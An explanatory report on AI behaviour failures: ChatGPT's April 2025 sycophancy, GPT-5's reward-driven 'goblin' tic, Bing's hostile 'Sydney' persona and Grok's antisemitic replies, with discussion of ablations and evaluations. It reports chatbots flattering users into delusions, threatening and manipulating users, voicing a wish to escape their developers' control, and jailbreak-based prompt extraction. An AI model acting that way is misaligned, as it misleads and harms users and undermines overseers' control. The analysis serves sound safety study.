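OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part". *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic chatbots mislead beginners, calls the claim about the weakened primary reward an extrapolation.

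Confirming the diagnosis would have required an ablation. OpenAI could have trained the same update without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, measured whether the flattery disappeared, and done the same for the other changes. It did not report such an experiment in either of its accounts. Each change had "looked beneficial" alone, but the tests behind that judgment did not track sycophancy, so this is weak evidence that only the combination was harmful. One of the changes might have caused most of the damage on its own.

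Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a faster and more confident diagnosis. On the Monday of the rollback, the teams that work on ChatGPT met, examined what had gone into HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no experiment that confirmed this. The teams seem to have reviewed the recent changes and picked the one that best explained the flattery.

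Georgetown Law cites a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which are programs that predict which of two answers people will prefer. The models often favored convincing answers that repeated a user's misconception over accurate answers that contradicted it. The study used 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. It makes the mechanism OpenAI proposed plausible but cannot show how much that mechanism contributed to the update's flattery.

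It is also unclear whether OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before the April update. In its longer account, OpenAI wrote that the update "introduced" this additional signal, but in its shorter one it described learning from the ratings as part of how it normally shapes its models. OpenAI may have used the ratings in some other way before, but it has not explained the difference between the two accounts.

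The system prompt may also have contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. Willison obtained copies of the prompt, extracted from ChatGPT by a well-known jailbreaker, from before and after the fix. The older copy instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The newer one lacked that instruction, and Willison took its removal to be part of the fix, though OpenAI had not confirmed this.

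The instruction cannot fully explain the flattery, because it was already in ChatGPT's prompt on March 27, four weeks before the update. The new model may have followed it more closely than the old one. OpenAI could have separated the effects of the model and the prompt by running both models with both prompts and comparing the four combinations. It has published no such comparison, and in its longer account it mentions the prompt only as a remedy.

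The rollback supports the view that something in the new version, HH, made the flattery worse. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also one of the updates Altman had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because that would have lost gains in mathematics, science and programming. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it cannot explain the flattery in GG and at most explains why HH was worse.

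After the rollback, a reporter for CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It offered to explore the idea as a metaphor but said there was no evidence that any human is literally divine. One sensible answer is weak evidence about a model that hundreds of millions of people use. The New York Times later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. The article attributes the harmful behavior to the versions in use throughout the spring and summer, and HH was in use for only four days of that period.

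Staff and users noticed the flattery by reading the model's answers, and OpenAI looked for the cause among its changes to training. No published account of the incident mentions anyone examining the model's weights or activations to detect or diagnose the fault. Researchers have since studied how models represent sycophantic agreement and praise internally.

### Whether existing tests could have caught it

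OpenAI later wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" because it cannot predict every issue. That is true in general but a poor excuse for missing sycophancy, which researchers had been discussing for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries trace the warning about "sycophant models" to 2021 and note that Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two public collections of test questions, one of them Anthropic's.

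OpenAI had also forbidden the behavior in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should act. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the document had an entire section on it. One rule, as quoted by Georgetown Law, is that the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. A tester can check this almost directly by asking each question twice, with the user leaning toward opposite answers, and counting how often the model's answer changes to match.

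Such a test can be small if the regression is large. Suppose, using invented figures, the old model changes its answer on 10 percent of the questions and the new one on 20 percent. About 200 questions for each version would be enough to detect the difference, by the same calculation that gave 4,200 runs for a three-point drop in coding.

It is less certain whether the older tests would have detected this fault. They mostly measured whether a model agrees with a user's factual errors or stated opinions, for example about politics or philosophy, while the complaints in April were largely about extravagant praise and encouragement. A model that refuses to agree that the earth is flat might still call a hopeless business plan genius.

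Adler (2025) had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, posted on May 8, he wrote that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". But he considered the lack of tests only part of the problem, and also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the rollback had really repaired ChatGPT.

Within days, outsiders built tests that measured more directly what users were complaining about. *Introducing the Glazing Score* (Thacker, 2025), published by April 30, presented a benchmark that Thacker created with a friend after seeing ChatGPT affirm that users were prophets or gods. The developer Tim Duffy released another, called syco-bench. The outsiders had the advantage of knowing what to look for, but if the Slack channel existed, OpenAI's staff knew too, and the company could have measured the behavior that concerned them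 before it decided to launch.

A test can still miss the behavior if it does not reproduce the conditions in which people use the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5. Some were held through the API, the programming interface that automated tests normally use, and the rest through the ChatGPT chat window. Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every conversation. The results differed greatly between the API and the chat window, and the paper concludes that testing through the API is not enough to judge a chatbot's effect on its users. In 2025, Anthropic gave a similar warning about its own tests of GPT-4o and other OpenAI models.

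OpenAI, then, could probably have caught the regression with a modest test of praise and agreement, run in ChatGPT itself, but a ready-made test is less likely to have been enough. Users caught the flattery because it was so crude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, argued in a post quoted by VentureBeat that people were talking about GPT-4o because it was "really, really bad at being a sycophant", and that a more skillful model would be harder to notice.

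### What OpenAI promised and what it now measures

In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its model approval process. It also said it would treat faults of behavior and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It promised to let some users volunteer to try certain updates before release, and to announce even subtle changes along with their known limitations.

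In its shorter account, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to let people choose among several personalities. It did not commit to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Joanne Jang, its head of model behavior, told users on Reddit that the company was developing more precise measures of sycophancy, because supportive praise differs from uncritical agreement. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them independently.

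OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores with GPT-5 in August 2025, in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests. On an offline evaluation where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in real conversations during early A/B tests and found that it fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. This fixed a weakness in the April process, because the company no longer relied only on whether users liked the answers. The comparison does not include HH.

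*LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides some independent support. In the chat window, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory compared the two models, also found GPT-5 safer, but she told The New York Times that it could not recognize harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. An October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 system card introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 percent. The system card for a later model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, includes estimates of how often the model will break OpenAI's content policies in actual use. OpenAI says earlier research showed that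 such estimates can predict whether a new model will cause a very large increase in violations.

A model's average rate of sycophancy can also hide higher rates on particular subjects. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis by Anthropic of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. An evaluation with few questions on such subjects would make a model look less sycophantic than it is.

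A low sycophancy score may even come from a new fault. A model that never changes its answers avoids giving in to mistaken users, but it also rejects valid corrections. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared a range of models, with and without measures to reduce sycophancy, and found that models that deferred less to users also tended to make less use of good information. It recommends measuring both. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) likewise argues that a remedy should preserve a model's ability to revise its answers.

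OpenAI still had commercial reasons to please its users. Many people disliked GPT-5's cooler manner, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Whether users came back each day had been one of the measures on which HH did best.

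## Goblins and other creatures in GPT-5 models, 2025 to 2026

Between November 2025 and April 2026, ChatGPT users saw goblins and gremlins mentioned more and more often in answers that had nothing to do with fantasy. OpenAI's GPT-5 models used the creatures as metaphors, often for faults and nuisances. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins." The goblins did far less harm than the flattery of April 2025, but OpenAI published more evidence about what caused them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes them to a reward signal the company had designed for a playful personality, one of several that users could select in ChatGPT's settings.

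### The first count and the second wave of complaints

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

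OpenAI detected the change in November but writes that it "did not look especially alarming", and the company seems to have taken no action for several months. That decision is hard to judge because OpenAI published only relative increases. If one answer in 10,000 had contained "goblin" before the launch, a rise of 175 percent would mean fewer than three in 10,000 afterwards, and most users would never have noticed. Using the word in a metaphor also doesn't make an answer wrong.

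GPT-5.4 followed in March 2026, and staff and users noticed a larger increase. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, the user pants2 reported in *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* that the word now came up in almost every conversation, and quoted ChatGPT's warning that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast". One user's chats cannot show how common the habit was, but the post linked to Reddit threads with similar complaints. OpenAI began a second investigation.

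The fault grew gradually over several model generations. OpenAI notes that other faults, by contrast, show up as a falling evaluation score or a sudden jump in a training metric and can be traced to a specific change. It is unclear when this fault began. OpenAI concedes that it may have started before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year.

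### Splitting the traffic by personality

The investigators first looked at where the creatures appeared in ChatGPT's production traffic. Each ChatGPT personality has its own system prompt, and the one for "Nerdy" told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin".

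Dividing a setting's share of the mentions by its share of the responses shows how its rate compares with the average for ChatGPT. For Nerdy the result is 0.667 / 0.025, or about 26.7 times the average. All other traffic produced 33.3 percent of the mentions in 97.5 percent of the responses, about 0.34 times the average. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975} \approx 78$$

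so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread the word "goblin" more evenly across the settings. Its concentration in the Nerdy setting suggested a cause specific to that setting, though not necessarily OpenAI's training of the model. The setting's prompt includes an instruction to use playful language, which could by itself produce some mentions of goblins. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

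Comparing model versions helps to separate these explanations. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'*, which read the figures from OpenAI's chart, reports that mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881 percent, or about 40-fold, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the Nerdy prompt and the people using it stayed roughly the same, the rise must have come from a change in the model. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion from the increase over successive releases and suspected the training that teaches its models to adopt a personality.

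### Comparing answers under each reward signal

OpenAI still had the answers the model had written during reinforcement learning, including many to the same tasks. The company used Codex, its programming agent, to help compare how the reward signals had scored answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and answers to the same task that did not. Comparing answers to the same task matters because a request for a fantasy story will produce more goblins than a tax question, and its answers might also receive higher scores for unrelated reasons.

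The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out at once. It gave higher scores to the answers with creature words in 76.2 percent of the datasets in the audit, whereas an unbiased reward would do so in about half. OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that yields this percentage is 21, with higher scores for creature words in 16. If the datasets were independent, an unbiased reward would give creature words higher scores in at least 16 of 21 only about 1.3 percent of the time. The bias was therefore probably real, but the percentage does not measure its size.

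The comparison also does not show that the signal rewarded the word itself. Answers that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The company could have replaced "goblin" with a duller word in otherwise identical answers and scored them again, but it reports no such test.

The distinction matters less for training than it may seem, because reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a high-scoring answer, including details that did not earn the score. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more extreme case in a small reasoning model, where short bursts of random tokens sometimes interrupted the reasoning without spoiling the final answer. Because training rewarded the successful answers, it was likely to reinforce the gibberish too.

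A slight preference for a word can have a large effect if training applies it many times. If each round of training made a rare word 10 percent more common, the word would be about 41 times as common after 39 rounds. But the model must already use the word occasionally, because reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. The Nerdy reward may therefore have amplified an older habit rather than created one. That would fit the complaints made before GPT-5.1.

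### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other traffic. To find out whether the behavior was spreading, the company tracked how often the model mentioned the creatures during training, with and without the prompt. As mentions increased with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

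The way a model chooses words may explain this. Suppose training raises the score of the token "goblin" by 0.7 in every context. At a temperature of 1, this roughly doubles the token's probability wherever it is rare, whether that probability was one in a thousand or one in a million. The relative increase is then the same with and without the prompt, although Nerdy users see far more additional goblins.

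In the released models, the habit varied by personality setting. PC Gamer reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions rose by 737 percent under Quirky and 265 percent under Friendly, but fell under Efficient and Professional. Prompts that call for a sober style may have suppressed the habit, or later training may have affected the settings differently. OpenAI's finding about the training samples does not mean that the habit spread equally to all of ChatGPT.

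OpenAI also described a feedback loop. If developers reuse rewarded answers that mention goblins for supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate those answers and then mentions goblins more often. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It measured some parts of this explanation and inferred the rest.

| Step in OpenAI's explanation | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
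|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favored creature words | Higher scores in 76.2 percent of datasets | Little |
| The reward made the words more common under Nerdy | Mentions under Nerdy rose during training | That this reward caused the rise |
| The habit transferred to other settings | Mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same proportion | That training under Nerdy caused this rise too |
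| Answers with the words entered the fine-tuning data | Many examples for GPT-5.5 contained them | That they came from the rewarded habit |
| Fine-tuning on those answers strengthened the habit | No published measurement | The whole step |

Two rates that rise together may have a common cause, such as another reward or a change in the training data. As with GPT-4o, OpenAI published no ablation, such as a training run without the Nerdy reward or one without creatures in the fine-tuning data. It wrote only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from Nerdy.

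Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example. They then measured how often the models used the word under other prompts. When the training prompt was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt. In one experiment the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the gap was only 10 to 17 points, depending on the model.

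The researchers found that a model's earlier training could make the habit spread more to other prompts, although the evidence above suggests that the Nerdy habit should have stayed mostly under the Nerdy prompt. They trained models under three different prompts and averaged the results. Models with no earlier training on goblins used the word in 63.8 percent of answers under the training prompt and in 0.4 percent under others. In a model that had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4 to 68.0 percent.

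This partly supports the feedback loop. If OpenAI's fine-tuning data included examples that mentioned goblins without the Nerdy prompt, they could have made what the model later learned under that prompt spread more easily. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through examples rather than rewards, and their models were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the experiments cannot confirm what happened in GPT-5.

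### The repairs and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, after launching GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. Total mentions would have fallen by about 66 percent if former Nerdy users then saw them only as often as everyone else. The retirement was a rough ablation of the personality's prompt, though it could not remove what the model had learned. The drop supports the finding that most of the mentions came from the Nerdy setting.

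For later training, OpenAI removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. By then it had found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so somebody had to look at how the models used each word before deciding what to filter. OpenAI did not publish any measurement of how well the new training worked.

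Zhao and colleagues tried a different remedy, which keeps the habit from spreading to other prompts without removing it from the one where it was trained. They trained a model to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt while penalizing any change in how it answered without a system prompt. In one model, the rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4 to 4.5 percent, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56 to 61 percent.

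These repairs came too late for GPT-5.5, because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy traffic from the comparison. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. If OpenAI had traced the increase in November, it might have corrected the training data for GPT-5.5, though it has not disclosed when that training began.

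Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got a drawing that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI instructed Codex never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

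The instruction became public because it appeared twice in the code of the Codex command-line tool, which OpenAI publishes. After Wired reported on it in late April, OpenAI published its explanation. PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid, which is fair because it left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI also supplied a command that starts Codex without the ban, so users can compare the model's behavior with and without it.

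Other products that used GPT-5.5 had no such instruction. Mint's *Why did OpenAI ban its Codex AI from talking about ‘goblins’* reports that some users of OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a person's computer, found their assistants talking about goblins unprompted. It also reports that Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous models, confirmed the increase in talk of goblins using its own traffic and said it gave the models no instruction about creatures. Arena's data confirm the habit independently of OpenAI but cannot show what caused it.

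One outside attempt to reproduce the habit shows that a small test can easily miss it. For *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the tester gave five GPT-5 models several short prompts, mostly ten times each. Asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten and GPT-5.5 never did. Goblins hardly appeared when the models were asked what to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure. The tester tentatively concluded that training on human feedback was probably not the cause and that coding personas might bring the habit out.

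OpenAI soon published an explanation that pointed to a reward signal after all. The tester had asked the models to name words or discuss fantasy, but users were complaining about metaphors in ordinary explanations. Ten answers were also too few to detect a rare word reliably, since a word that occurs in 3 percent of answers will be absent from all ten about 74 percent of the time.

### Why a word is easier to trace than flattery

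People who read the model's answers noticed the goblins, and OpenAI then used word counts and reward scores to find the probable cause. In its account, OpenAI does not mention anyone inspecting the models' weights or activations. OpenAI published weaker evidence about GPT-4o, with no comparison of how the suspected reward had scored flattering and candid answers.

OpenAI could search for goblins at every stage because a program can tell with near certainty whether an answer contains the word. A person or another model has to judge whether an answer is flattering, and both make mistakes. Suppose that 7.8 percent of answers in one setting are flattering, compared with 0.1 percent elsewhere, a ratio of 78, as for goblins. A judge that recognizes 80 percent of flattering answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 10.9 percent of answers in the first setting and 5.1 percent elsewhere,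 a ratio of about two. With enough traffic OpenAI could still detect the difference, but it would look much like ordinary variation between settings.

Even when a habit can be measured by counting words, someone has to know which words to count. In November, OpenAI checked the frequency of "goblin" because one researcher had happened to notice the word. A company could instead compare the frequency of every word before and after an update, but if it tested 50,000 words at the 5 percent significance level, about 2,500 would appear to have changed by chance. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but many of the remaining words would have changed for harmless reasons, such as events in the news.

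Model internals could be more useful for habits that no particular word identifies, and they have helped to uncover a training-data fault in another case. Zhao and colleagues used them to study why some habits spread. They averaged a model's activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without each system prompt, and measured the distance between the two averages. The greater this distance was before training, the more the learned behavior stayed limited to that prompt. The correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other, averaged over four behaviors that included flattery and cheating on programming tests.

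Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of a trained model's activations with those of the untrained model to find where the habit depended on them. In models that mentioned goblins under only one prompt, the replacement had the most effect at the tokens of the system prompt. In the model that mentioned goblins under every prompt, it had the most effect at the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer, which are the same under every prompt. A developer could measure the distance before training to judge which personalities are most likely to spread a habit, although Zhao and colleagues caution that this measure only ranks prompts and does not predict how far a particular behavior will spread.

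## Hostile personas in Bing (2023) and Grok (2025)

A language model can imitate many kinds of writer, and developers train and instruct it to write as a helpful assistant. Sometimes another character, or persona, appears instead and lasts for a whole conversation. In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot for its search engine, Bing, insulted and threatened some of its first users. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on Musk's social network, X.

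Both companies blamed the text that the model had received rather than the model itself. Such text, whether a system prompt or a long conversation, can trigger a behavior, but the behavior also depends on a disposition, which is a tendency left by training to respond to such input in that way. Identifying the trigger does not explain the disposition, and if a company removes only the trigger, a different one may later bring out the same disposition.

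### Bing's "Sydney" conversations

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers in early February 2023. Its chatbot ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, then unreleased. Within days, testers were publishing strange conversations. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot insisted that the year was 2022 and told people who corrected it to "change their attitude". Pringle (2023) reported on the complaints on February 14 in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. The same day, Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published the chatbot's instructions, posted a reply in which the chatbot called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". In many of these conversations, the chatbot called itself Sydney, Microsoft's code name for the project.

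The best-known conversation took place that evening and lasted two hours. Roose (2023) described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, published in The New York Times, which also printed the transcript. Roose asked about the chatbot's rules and feelings, introduced the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a hidden "shadow self", and invited the chatbot to describe its own without any filter. It replied that it was tired of the Bing team's control and wanted to be free. About an hour in, it told Roose that it loved him, and it later claimed that he did not love his wife. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave ordinary shopping advice and then declared its love again.

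Roose acknowledged that he had pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone. The technology writer Ben Thompson reported in Stratechery that using other people's prompts never seemed to reproduce their results, perhaps because Microsoft kept updating the product. He eventually got hostile replies another way, and noticed that the chatbot tended to return to its normal manner whenever it ran a web search. The published conversations therefore show that the chatbot could turn hostile, but not how often it did.

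### Warnings before the launch

Users had complained about a chatbot called Sydney more than two months before the launch. On November 23, 2022, a user in India named Deepa Gupta posted several of its replies on Microsoft's support forum. Mollman's *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (2023) quotes one in which the chatbot told her she was "alone and powerless" and that nobody would believe her if she reported it. Willison's *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving* quotes another in which it called itself "perfect and superior". Marcus's *What did they know, and when did they know it?* cites another complaint, from December 5.

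Mollman could not confirm that Gupta's quotations were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment on them. But they closely resemble the replies that testers published in February, and Gupta posted her quotations before those replies were available to copy.

The complaints do not seem to have reached the people who could have acted on them. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* reports that a customer service representative asked in reply, "Is this regarding a Bing issue?" In February Mikhail Parakhin, Microsoft's head of web services, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

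OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early in 2023 against using the model without training it further, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* adds that OpenAI was particularly worried about inaccurate or unhinged replies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, later defended the launch by saying the company had first done a lot of work to build a "safety harness" around the model.

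Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) describes red teaming of GPT-4 from the late summer of 2022 and many further rounds on the chatbot itself. Microsoft also built a system in which one program simulated the user, following templates that experts had written to provoke harmful content, and GPT-4 graded the resulting conversations. The document does not make clear how much of this system existed in February. The new measures covered jailbreaks, harmful content and claims unsupported by the search results, so a chatbot could score well on all of them and still declare its love for a married user.

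### Long sessions and the limit on turns

About a week after the launch, Microsoft explained the behavior in *The new Bing & Edge*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into replying in a tone the company had not designed. Microsoft suspected that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. The same post reported that 71 percent of ratings on the chatbot's answers were thumbs-up, another sign that average approval is a poor measure of rare faults.

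Parakhin explained on Twitter that if a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could lose track of who had written what and then predict the user's next message instead of answering. This is plausible because a language model continues text, and a hostile exchange usually continues with more hostility.

Microsoft soon limited testers to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns and only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Five days later it raised the limits to six and 60 because testers wanted longer chats. It added that it would not typically find such long sessions in internal testing. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, had told Roose that these things would be "impossible to discover in the lab". However, an automated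 user like the one in Microsoft's testing system could hold a conversation of any length.

Microsoft's explanation based on session length only partly fits the published conversations. Roose asked for an unfiltered shadow self in his sixteenth message, close to the length Microsoft gave. Under the new limit, his session would have ended when he asked to see the chatbot's rules. But in the exchange Thompson printed, the chatbot answered the sixth question with several paragraphs about how it might take revenge on von Hagen, which a filter then deleted. Thompson had told it to pretend that its rules did not apply, so the content of a request could matter as much as the length of the session.

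Microsoft could have separated the effect of session length from that of Roose's question by asking the question at the start of a new session and by holding equally long sessions about a neutral topic, such as lawn mowers. It published no such comparison. The five-turn limit does not settle the matter either, because Microsoft made other changes at about the same time. Mollman found that the chatbot now ended the conversation when someone asked about Sydney or its feelings. Microsoft's release notes also mention improvements to behavior that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial". Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* shows that the company later allowed sessions as long as those it had blamed, so the five-turn limit was no longer what kept Sydney from returning.

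Microsoft also did not explain why a confused model should become jealous or vindictive rather than incoherent. Scott told Roose he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) compares the chatbot to an improvising actor who accepts and extends whatever a partner suggests. This explains the shadow self well, since Roose had proposed it, but explains the declaration of love less well, since he repeatedly tried to stop it.

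A comparison with ChatGPT suggests that training contributed to Bing's behavior. In *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, the safety researcher Evan Hubinger observed that many of the failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's, and he was surprised at how poor the fine-tuning appeared. He also raised the possibility that such behavior is harder to remove from more capable models. OpenAI's reported warning about insufficient training supports the explanation of poor fine-tuning, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft has published a test of it. According to the Journal, OpenAI gave only a few teams at Microsoft access to its models' weights, so most of Microsoft's researchers could not have examined the model's internals. Microsoft's public account addresses what triggered the behavior but not why the model was prone to it.

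### The first changes to Grok's instructions

X users can bring Grok into a public conversation by writing "@grok" in a post, and many use it to check facts or settle arguments. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that in February 2025 users discovered a new line in Grok's system prompt that had briefly kept it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Grok's developer blamed a recent hire from OpenAI.

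In May, Grok became fixated on claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Since its replies were public, users saw the fault at once. xAI attributed it to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that the change was made at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. In both February and May, users found the problem and xAI traced it to an instruction, though in February users had also found the instruction themselves.

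By the summer, xAI was publishing Grok's system prompts, so outsiders could compare versions. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the July 4 weekend the company added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new instruction was to assume that media viewpoints were biased. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) described the complaints that followed.

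Some users asked Grok itself about their suspicions. Zvi's *No, Grok, No* reproduces an exchange in which it answered that "no code was changed for bias". A model has no record of its developer's changes unless someone puts one into its context, so such a denial is not evidence.

### July 7 and 8

xAI's account of what happened next, *Update on where has @grok been*, is unusually detailed. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company updated some code upstream of the Grok bot, meaning code that prepares the input before the model receives it. The update unexpectedly added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. There were eleven of them. They told the model, among other things, that it was "maximally based" (internet slang for unafraid of others' opinions), that it should not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media, and that it should leave out links and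 citations.

During the night and the next day, Grok published antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI says it noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and began investigating immediately. At 3:13 p.m. it switched the bot off on X, just over 16 hours after the update. The company does not say whether its own monitoring or complaints from users came first. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reports that Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the bot insulted the country's president.

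xAI also described its usual checks. It first evaluates a new model by itself, then connects it to the Grok bot and tests the two together, with red teaming and with imitations of the kinds of people who post on X. Those tests might have caught the fault, but xAI describes them as steps for releasing a new model. The July update changed only the surrounding code, and the company does not say whether it ran the tests again. Afterwards it added further checks before release and more monitoring.

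### Finding the responsible lines by ablation

To learn which of the old instructions had caused the behavior, xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments". In a prompt ablation, a tester takes the conversations in which the fault appeared and generates many new replies with the full prompt. The tester then removes one line, generates the replies again and compares how often the fault occurs. If *r* is the rate of hostile replies, the effect of line *i* is

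$$\text{effect}(i) = r(\text{all lines}) - r(\text{all lines except } i)$$

The method needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals, so it takes much less compute than repeating a training run without one reward signal. Anthropic later used it on Claude Code's system prompt.

Finding the responsible line this way still takes many replies, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary randomly. Suppose that 5 percent of replies are hostile with the full prompt and 1 percent are hostile without the responsible line. A tester needs about 280 replies for each version to detect the difference reliably, according to the formula used above for coding tasks. Testing the full prompt and the eleven versions with one line missing would take about 3,400 replies.

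Removing single lines can mislead when lines work together. The table gives the rate of hostile replies for two invented cases.

| Lines in the prompt | Either line is enough | Both lines are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 0% |
| First line only | 5% | 0% |
| Second line only | 5% | 0% |
| Both lines | 5% | 5% |

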